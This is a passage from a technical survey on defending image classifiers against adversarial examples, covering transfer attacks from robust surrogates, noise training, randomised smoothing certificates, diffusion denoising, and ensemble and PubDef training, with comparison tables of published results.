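| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 15.3% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

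A training budget of 0.1 is tiny for ImageNet, where the attack itself could make a change with a length of about 24. Yet the attack was most successful against every convolutional target when the attacker's model was trained with this budget. With larger training budgets, success against those targets fell again.

Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. As the surrogate becomes more robust, it stops using many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use, so an attack on the surrogate no longer changes those features.

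Attacks on adversarially trained targets kept improving as the surrogate became more robust. Examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 hardly transferred to networks trained at an L2 budget of 3, but examples from surrogates trained at larger budgets succeeded substantially more often. The best surrogate for an undefended target can therefore be a poor choice for a defended one.

### Smoothness gained, similarity lost

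Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with the same two quantities, smoothness and gradient similarity. They measured both on surrogates trained with a range of adversarial budgets. At small budgets, smoothness improved quickly while similarity to ordinary targets fell gradually. At larger budgets, the surrogate was already so smooth that it could get little smoother, but similarity kept falling.

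They then compared many kinds of surrogate on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Smoothness and similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in attack success, depending on the target and the budget. Similarity mattered more at small budgets. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, its correlation with success was 0.91 at 4/255, compared with 0.54 for smoothness, but at 16/255 the two were nearly equal. This makes sense because an attacker who moves farther from the image needs a gradient that stays useful over a greater distance.

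Smoothness alone did not predict which surrogates did better. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. SAM surrogates were less smooth than those trained with a penalty on the input gradient, yet they did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, though worse in 21 of 24 on ImageNette.

### When copying the target's training helps

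To test matched surrogates, the same researchers trained VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10 in six ways and attacked each with three ResNet-18 surrogates: an ordinary one, one trained like the target, and one trained with SAM plus a penalty on how steeply the scores change with the image. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks.

| Training of the target | Ordinary surrogate | Matched surrogate | SAM and penalty |
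|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |
| Cutout (blanks out a region) | 76.3% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 79.5% | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Mixup (blends two images) | 69.3% | 54.4% | 94.5% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% |

An evaluator who attacked the more strongly adversarially trained target using only the ordinary surrogate would have reported a success rate of 22.5%, but a matched surrogate reaches 69.6%. Most of the target's apparent resistance to transfer came from the mismatch between it and the ordinary surrogate.

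Training the surrogate with the target's method lowered the attack's success rate when that method was CutMix, mixup or label smoothing. With mixup, the success rate fell by 15 points even though the average cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients rose from 0.038 to 0.160. Mixup tends to make CIFAR-10 networks less smooth, so a surrogate gradient that agrees with the target's at the original image may soon stop agreeing as the attack changes the image.

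The surrogate with SAM and a penalty beat the matched one against five of the six targets without imitating any of them. Zhang and colleagues report that the best surrogate always combined SAM with either this input penalty or one on the length of the loss gradient. A test with a matched surrogate is therefore not necessarily the worst case for the defender.

### Averaging the attack's gradient over noise

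An attacker can also use noise without retraining anything. At each step, the attacker makes several noisy copies of the current image, computes the surrogate's gradient on each, and steps along the average:

ḡ(x) = average of ∇ₓL(x + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, proved that this average changes slowly from one point to the next. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is never longer than B. The rate at which ḡ changes along a direction u of length one is the average of ∇ₓL(x + δ) · (u · δ)/σ². The gradient contributes at most B, and u · δ is a single Gaussian number whose average size is σ√(2/π). Multiplying these gives

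‖ḡ(x) − ḡ(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (B/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

The published theorem has σ² in place of σ, but the integral in its proof gives σ. If B is 2 and σ is 0.1, the averaged gradients at two points 0.05 apart can differ by at most about 0.8. Doubling σ halves that limit, but the average then includes points farther from the image and is less informative about the image itself.

A steadier gradient should depend less on details peculiar to the surrogate. The 2018 experiments with VGG and DenseNet described earlier support this, since averaging over noise brought the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. Yun and colleagues found that combining many alterations of the image works better than relying on one. None of the ten types they tested individually matched the leading attacks, but a combination of 33 methods fooled adversarially trained ImageNet networks 91.8% of the time at 16/255, compared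 with 82.5% for the best existing attack.

Noise does not always help an attacker against defended targets. UNDP-DT, one of the four existing attacks in the comparison, adds uniform noise, drops patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the image. It was the best of the four on ordinary networks, at 85.0%, but the worst on adversarially trained ones, at 65.4%.

Averaging also leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. If an ordinary surrogate relies on fine detail that a noise-trained target ignores, smoothing its gradient can't make it rely on the features the target uses, but training it on noise might.

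### Attacks from one defended model to another

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures at a budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions. Their transfer test used four small surrogate architectures and eight larger targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 images at a budget of 16/255 using MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

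| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained targets looked safer than the other targets when the surrogate was ordinary, but were more vulnerable when it was adversarially trained too. Switching to the adversarially trained surrogate lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points. They classify only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly, so the ordinary surrogates had done fairly little damage.

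Awad and colleagues attribute this to shared features. They mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. For an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Disturbing the features of a whole object is more likely to disrupt other networks that also use them.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the attack budget, 16/255, was eight times the training budget. White-box PGD at only 5/255 reduced the adversarially trained targets to between 6% and 13% accuracy, so at 16/255 they had little robustness left for a transferred attack to overcome.

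*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, criticises such large budgets, arguing that a change of 16/255 can degrade the picture enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. Its main tests used 4/255.

As described earlier, attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled the adversarially trained one, even though the two models shared an architecture. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained model also transferred poorly to the ordinary one, with the best of seven succeeding 6.4% of the time.

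Sharing the type of training helped the attack more than sharing the architecture. PGD examples from three other adversarially trained networks, none of them a ResNet, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 about 7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for examples from the ordinary ResNet-50. The 7% rate is a little over a fifth of the white-box attack's success rate.

*RobustBlack* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Robust surrogates raised success against robust targets by 6.42 points on average, but did 35.19 points worse than ordinary surrogates against an ordinary ResNet-50. The second result seems to contradict the gains that Springer et al. and Awad et al. saw on ordinary targets. The difference is probably due to how strongly the surrogates were trained, since heavy adversarial training makes a surrogate less similar to ordinary networks.

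A surrogate doesn't need to be especially robust. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. More robust surrogates were not consistently more successful, though ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

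### What this implies for noise-trained targets

None of these experiments uses a surrogate and a target both trained on Gaussian noise, and a published test of that pairing is hard to find. The answer below is therefore an inference from other kinds of training.

Training the surrogate on the same noise as the target will probably help the attacker. Matched surrogates did better in two cases, adversarial training and Cutout, and both change the images but not the labels, as Gaussian augmentation does. CutMix, mixup and label smoothing all alter the labels. Noise training also approximates a penalty on the input gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that surrogates with such a penalty had an average gradient cosine of 0.174 with an adversarially trained target, compared with 0.178 for a matched surrogate and 0.131 for an ordinary one. If different ways of flattening the gradient lead networks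 towards similar features, two networks trained on the same noise should learn features at least as similar.

The effect may be smaller than with adversarial training because two noise-trained networks may not share all the fragile patterns they depend on. They must still depend on many, since they keep little accuracy under white-box attack. But ordinary networks depend on fragile patterns even more, and attacks between separately trained ordinary networks often work well.

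Under PGD attacks from a matched surrogate, LISArD's ResNet-18 would probably have an accuracy between the 13.92% it kept against a white-box attacker and the 83.54% it kept against an ordinary surrogate.

The experiment would need few resources. It requires a noise-trained target and several surrogates with different random starting weights, because *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* found noticeable differences even between surrogates trained in the same way. Some surrogates should use the target's σ, others a lower or higher one, and at least one should combine SAM with an input penalty. It would also make sense to run the attacks with and without random resizing, which weakened attacks from adversarially trained surrogates in Jiang and Chen's tests and might also weaken attacks from other smooth surrogates. If the target's accuracy under attack stayed near the level found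 with an ordinary surrogate, noise training would protect even against gray-box attackers who know the training recipe. If it fell close to the white-box level, the defence would mostly have depended on the attacker not using noise.

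## What is gained by adding noise at test time as well?

Noise training alone may protect a classifier only until attackers train their surrogates on noise too. If the owner also adds noise at test time, and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, the owner can prove a guarantee that holds against every attacker. This method is called randomised smoothing. Lécuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, and Bai Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee, but both results understated the protection. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the exact guarantee.

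### How the vote works

The network that labels each noisy copy is the base classifier, and the majority vote is the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the image to be classified, using the same σ, and note the most common label.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
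4. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the label's true share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true share is smaller.
5. If p is above one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 needs fresh copies because the first 100 were used to choose the label and would be biased towards it. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get that label, p is 0.90.

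An owner who wants a label without a certificate can use far fewer noisy copies and abstain when the top label's lead over the second could be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

The guarantee applies to any base classifier, but one trained without noise labels noisy copies so badly that few of its predictions can be certified. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for related methods that use Laplace or uniform noise and limit the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, three of these methods certified 10% to 13% of images without noise training, which is hardly better than guessing, and 56% to 70% with it.

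### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the base classifier gives one label to a share of at least p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives that label to every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses an upper limit q on the share of the second label. It gives the same radius when q = 1 − p.

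The proof starts with an attacker who moves the image by δ, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. We know only that the region where the base classifier gives the original label contained a share of at least p of the copies around x. The proof therefore finds the region meeting this condition that would lose the most votes.

An argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that this worst region has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain exactly a share p of the original copies, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker moves straight towards it, so the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖, and the label's share falls to

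Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This share of the votes is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). A region of any other shape keeps at least as large a share, so the label still has a majority for any such δ.

The formula is the same one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. They had to assume that the network's boundary was roughly flat, but that assumption is unnecessary here because a flat boundary is the worst case. The radius is also the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone, because a base classifier with this flat boundary fails just beyond it.

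### A worked example

Take σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. An attacker who spreads a change of this length evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each value by

0.64 / √3072 ≈ 0.0116, or about 2.9/255

The certificate therefore covers every L∞ attack up to about 2.9/255, but not the usual budget of 8/255. Covering 8/255 requires R to be at least 1.74, which takes 99.97% of the votes at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, about 96% would be enough, but the base classifier would have to recognise much noisier images.

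The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed roughly 3.8σ, which is about 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

### Who the guarantee covers

The proof covers every change shorter than R, however the attacker found it, so knowing the weights, the training data or σ doesn't help, and neither does a surrogate trained on the same noise. But the attacker must not be able to predict the particular noise drawn for the vote, because the 0.1% error rate assumes that the image was chosen independently of that noise.

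An attacker inside the radius can still make the procedure abstain by pushing the leading label's share down to barely above one half, even though that label still has the true majority.

The guarantee does not cover the base classifier on its own. In the worked example, up to 10% of the noisy copies get a wrong label, and one of those errors could lie very close to the original image without contradicting the theorem. The base classifier could even mislabel the original itself, because a single point does not affect the vote. Training on noise without the vote, as in the LISArD experiments, therefore provides no certificate.

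### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of error in the vote.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a ResNet-50. No other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time. The next large improvement came from removing the noise from the copies before classifying them. Salman and colleagues had proposed this in 2020 as denoised smoothing and trained their own denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead used a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures.

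A diffusion model is trained on images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α depends on a time step. Dividing by √α leaves the original image plus noise with variance (1 − α)/α. The defender finds the time step at which this variance equals σ², scales the noisy copy by √α, and uses the model to estimate the clean image. An ordinary classifier then labels the estimate. For example, if σ is 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1, α is 0.8. This is equivalent to σ = 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

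Image generators normally remove noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues removed it in a single step, because each extra step adds a little new noise and can destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) confirmed on ImageNet that the variation from extra steps lowers clean accuracy.

The table shows certified accuracy at two L2 radii.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
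|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 49% | 37% | 43% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, denoiser and hardened classifier | 74% | 64% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They point out that the denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives the original image plus σ times the estimation error. This error can make the image unlike anything the classifier saw in training. They therefore search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. Their method certified 74% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning on images with random noise removed.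 They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

The CIFAR-10 comparison also mixes networks of different sizes. Carlini and colleagues used a large vision transformer pretrained on extra images, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller ResNet-110. On the ResNet-110, Carlini and colleagues' method with fine-tuning certified 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 42.8% at 1.0, both lower than Hedayatnia and colleagues' results.

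Some newer results are harder to compare. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports beating every method in its comparison, with 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues had already reached 54.6% and 56% at those radii. The 2026 paper also reports a certified accuracy of 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is eight times σ, far more than 100,000 votes can certify, so the paper's certificates cannot rest on the theorem above alone.

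All these radii are small in L∞ terms, especially on ImageNet. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, alters each value by only a third of a brightness step, while the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to 6.1. On CIFAR-10, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) certified 25.9% of images at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5, but covering an L∞ budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has far higher robust accuracy at that budget, though this accuracy is not proven.

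### The cost in accuracy and computation

A larger σ can certify larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduced this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. An attacker's change to the image might also change the chosen σ, and the theorem would then no longer apply, so the method chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier that has its own certified radius. The final guarantee holds within the smaller of the two radii, and the two chances of error add up. At radii from 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that used per-image noise. Classifying an image took about 60% more computation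 than with ordinary smoothing.

Certification is slow because it runs the network on many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies a second, or about two minutes per certified image. DensePure, which uses repeated denoising and extra votes, took up to 52 minutes for one ImageNet image, according to *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025).

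Lei and colleagues trained a single network to represent clean and noisy versions of a picture similarly, so it can label a noisy copy without a separate denoiser. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy averaged 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and it needed about 85 times less computation to run. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion methods, with competitive accuracy.

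Prediction takes much less computation without a certificate. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, and reached 65% accuracy. This is still a hundred times the computation of a single prediction.

### One noisy copy, and attacks that average

Classifying a single noisy copy of the image needs less computation than taking a vote over many. This defence provides no certificate of robustness, so its value has to be tested with attacks. Ordinary PGD has trouble attacking it because each gradient is computed with one random draw of the noise, while the classifier will use another.

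Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, addresses this by averaging the gradient over m draws at every step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ + δⱼ, y) ) )

This is the same averaging that Yun and colleagues applied to a surrogate, but here the noise belongs to the target.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. They added noise with a variance of 0.032 (σ of about 0.18) during both training and testing. They also tried a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to those of a different colour, so that edges stay sharp. The attacks had white-box access and an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

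| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Ten-step attack | EOT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Noise raised accuracy under the ten-step attack from 0.2% to 25.5%, but the EOT attack cut this to 12.0%. Averaging over the noise explains only part of this drop, because the EOT attack also took 50 steps instead of ten. The same change of attack lowered accuracy by almost eight points for the adversarially trained network, which has no noise to average over. The ten-step attack was evidently weak, since it did less damage than single-step FGSM to all three networks in the table that used noise or adversarial training.

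The 12.0% is probably still too high, since the EOT attack averaged over only two draws of noise per step. It is close to the 13.92% that LISArD kept under white-box PGD with no noise at test time, but the networks and training methods differ, so the similarity is only suggestive. Stalder and colleagues report no result for a network with noise in training alone, a comparison that would show what the test-time noise added.

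The filter did almost nothing by itself but added 11 points to the noise defence's accuracy under the ten-step attack and seven under EOT. Stalder and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the regions that the network misclassifies. Noise tends to move an attacked image out of a thin region, while a filter moves it towards realistic pictures and out of regions far from the original image. Running the filter 50 times instead of ten at test time raised accuracy under EOT to 30.8%, but Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may mask gradients.

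Adding noise and filtering to large adversarially trained networks gave much higher figures. The best network had 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, slightly more than the 73.71% of RobustBench's best entry, and 73.00% under the EOT version. Its clean accuracy was 90.12%, while the RobustBench entry's was 93.68%. In one smaller network, the noise and filter raised accuracy from 64.40% under standard AutoAttack to 70.9% under the EOT version.

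Noise reduced clean accuracy less on larger images. On Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise with σ of about 0.32 lowered clean accuracy only from 87.9% to 87.4%. It raised accuracy under the EOT attack at 4/255 from 11.5% to 36.1%. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise.

### Noise inside the network

Preble and colleagues added noise to the signals inside a small network, an idea taken from the variable responses of neurons in the brain. They measured how an attack changed the signals in one layer, then drew Gaussian noise that was strongest in the directions where those changes were largest. They kept the earlier layers fixed and trained the later ones on the noisy signals.

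On Fashion-MNIST, the network with this structured noise kept 54% accuracy under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10, compared with 26% for equally strong unstructured noise. Noise modelled on the network's response to ordinary Gaussian noise in the image, rather than to an attack, protected the network about as well.

More noise improved accuracy under strong white-box attacks but lowered clean accuracy. Gaussian augmentation, which added noise to the input during both training and testing, was generally better than structured noise at small and medium attack budgets. Adversarial training was better still, keeping 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.10, compared with 57% for structured noise. The main tests used AutoPGD, PGD, FGSM and the Square Attack. The standard versions of these attacks don't average over noise, so stronger attacks that do might reduce the benefit of structured noise.

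### Why random defences often fail

Attackers can often break random defences without averaging over several random draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, revisited five published defences that other researchers had broken with EOT, including Guo and colleagues' image transformations. Ordinary attacks that used one draw per step succeeded 96% to 100% of the time when they ran for enough steps, because successive steps average over different draws.

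Averaging gradients over several noise draws helped the attack against strong Gaussian noise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, and with the same number of gradient calculations, targeted PGD succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step.

Gao and colleagues also argue that training on a defence's own noise undermines the defence. The training teaches the network to ignore the noise, but the noise protects the network partly by changing its output. They illustrate this with two classes of single numbers, scattered with variance 1 around −1 and +1, and a classifier that outputs the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. If the noise has variance 1 and the attacker can move each number by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

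| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Adding noise at test time lowers accuracy under attack, because it causes mistakes even without an attacker. Noise seems to help in the third column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, because that column leaves out the examples with those mistakes. Retraining removes some of the mistakes that noise causes, and a majority vote returns the classifier to its performance before the noise was added.

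This example does not contradict the certificate. Its classifier has a single flat boundary, and Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged. In an image classifier with curved boundaries, a vote can correct for small pockets of error near an image. Gao and colleagues accept that smoothing is still valid for certification.

They found the same conflict in real networks. On ImageNette, when the defence added noise with σ of 0.3 or more at test time, targeted attacks almost never succeeded against a network that had not trained on noise. After fine-tuning on that noise, the network classified unaltered images better, but the attacks succeeded much more often.

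Randomness can also make standard tests misleading. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of each of three classifiers and trained only this front end, briefly and with very small steps. This masked gradients so well that PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks mostly failed. The gradient-free Square Attack could still lower accuracy, so Boytsov et al. made the system pick one of the three models at random for each prediction.

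On CIFAR-10, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends, this system kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that bypassed the front end reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. When AutoAttack detects a random defence, it prints a warning that recommends its randomised version, but Boytsov and colleagues point out that this version contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.

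Random preprocessing can be useful against an attacker who can send the target only a few queries, because the noise makes the answers less informative. A transfer attacker who sends no queries does not use these answers, so noise in the target cannot disrupt the search for a perturbation and can only reduce the effect of the finished one.

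## How does noise training compare with other defences against transferred attacks?

A defender who trains on Gaussian noise doesn't have to guess which surrogate the attacker will use. In most other defences against transferred attacks, the defender picks some networks, makes adversarial examples on them, and trains the target to label those examples correctly. How well this works depends on how closely the attacker's surrogate resembles those networks. In ordinary adversarial training, the defender makes the examples on the target itself, which is the most dangerous surrogate an attacker could use.

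### Adversarial examples from other networks

In 2017, PGD was too slow for adversarial training on ImageNet, so Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had trained an Inception v3, a convolutional network, on single-step examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that this network had learned to spoil the attack rather than resist it. The attack was Step-LL, a version of FGSM that steps towards the label with the lowest score, y_LL:

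x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

At a budget of 16/256, the network kept 73.4% accuracy under white-box Step-LL but only 63.7% when the same attack was computed on an undefended Inception v4. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient cut white-box accuracy to 35.2%, while taking two gradient steps cut it only to 41.7%. Close to the image, a random direction therefore helped the attack more than the network's own gradient did.

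This can happen because the attack is computed from the same weights that are being trained, so training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making its gradient useless to a single-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues removed the second option by computing some of the examples on pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed. In each batch, they replaced half of the images with Step-LL examples from either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, chosen at random.

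They tested the result by transferring five kinds of attack from three networks not used in training, and from the three combined. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging of these attacks.

| Training of Inception v3 | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
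| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

Ensemble training improved resistance to transferred attacks but not to a capable white-box attacker. Under the attack with a random first step, the ensemble-trained network was about as accurate as the single-step network.

A larger network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% average accuracy on attacked images. The final winner, a denoising defence, also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

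Their theoretical guarantee covers future attacks only if these are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. In their tests, the strongest transferred attacks were single-step ones. Later methods such as OPS transfer far better, so the figures in the table would probably be lower against a present-day attacker.

### Adversarial examples from earlier checkpoints

Ensemble training requires several trained networks before the main training can start. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, avoided this by using earlier versions of the same network. They saved a copy each time the training loss dropped by another 0.2, and stopped saving once the loss fell below 0.5. Each batch mixed clean images, FGSM examples from the current network and FGSM examples from one saved copy. They switched to a different copy every quarter of a pass through the training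 data.

The "gray-box" attacker computes the attack on partly trained networks, including the target's own checkpoints. An outsider would rarely have those checkpoints but could train a similar network and stop early. Attacks computed on the earliest checkpoints did the most damage to adversarially trained networks, which fits Miller and Vosoughi's later finding that attacks from undertrained surrogates transfer well.

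On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on noise had a lowest accuracy of 79.28% across all checkpoints, compared with 56.09% for one trained on its own FGSM examples. Ensemble training gave 54% to 56%, though on a larger network.

Vivek and colleagues used only FGSM in their comparison, and one result suggests that gradient masking remained. On CIFAR-100, their network's worst accuracy was 65.43% at a budget of 8/255 but 67.41% at 16/255. The larger budget permits every change the smaller one does, so a well-aimed attack can't do less damage with it.

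### PubDef's game against public models

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes a weaker attacker than the gray-box one. This attacker can download any public model for the same task and run any known attack on it, but doesn't have the target's weights or training set and can't train or fine-tune a network. The attacker also can't run query attacks, which the defender expects to stop with other measures, such as query limits.

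The attacker then chooses from a finite set of public models and attack algorithms, and Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a game. In a small version with four public models and PGD as the only attack, the defender trains four targets, each against examples from one public model. The defender then picks a target at random, and the attacker picks a surrogate at random. If both set the probabilities of their picks optimally, the defender averages 73.0% accuracy.

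A single network trained on all four attacks does better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy depending on the attack. Its training goal is

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, y)

where xᵢ is the image altered by attack i and πᵢ is the probability of that attack. No efficient method is known for solving this larger game exactly, so PubDef uses a shortcut and usually draws one attack at random for each training step. The altered images don't depend on θ, so the defender can make them all in advance.

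Training against every public model would take too much computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by training method: normal training, adversarial training under L∞, adversarial training under L2, and training for resistance to common corruptions such as blur and noise. They used one model from each group on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they left out the L2 group because such models were hard to find.

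The test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms to make 264 attacks, and counted only the result of the most damaging one. TRS in the table is Yang and colleagues' ensemble method, which makes networks smooth and their gradients dissimilar.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
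| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 62–63% |

PubDef trained only on PGD examples from three or four surrogates, but attacks it had not trained on lowered its accuracy by a further 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

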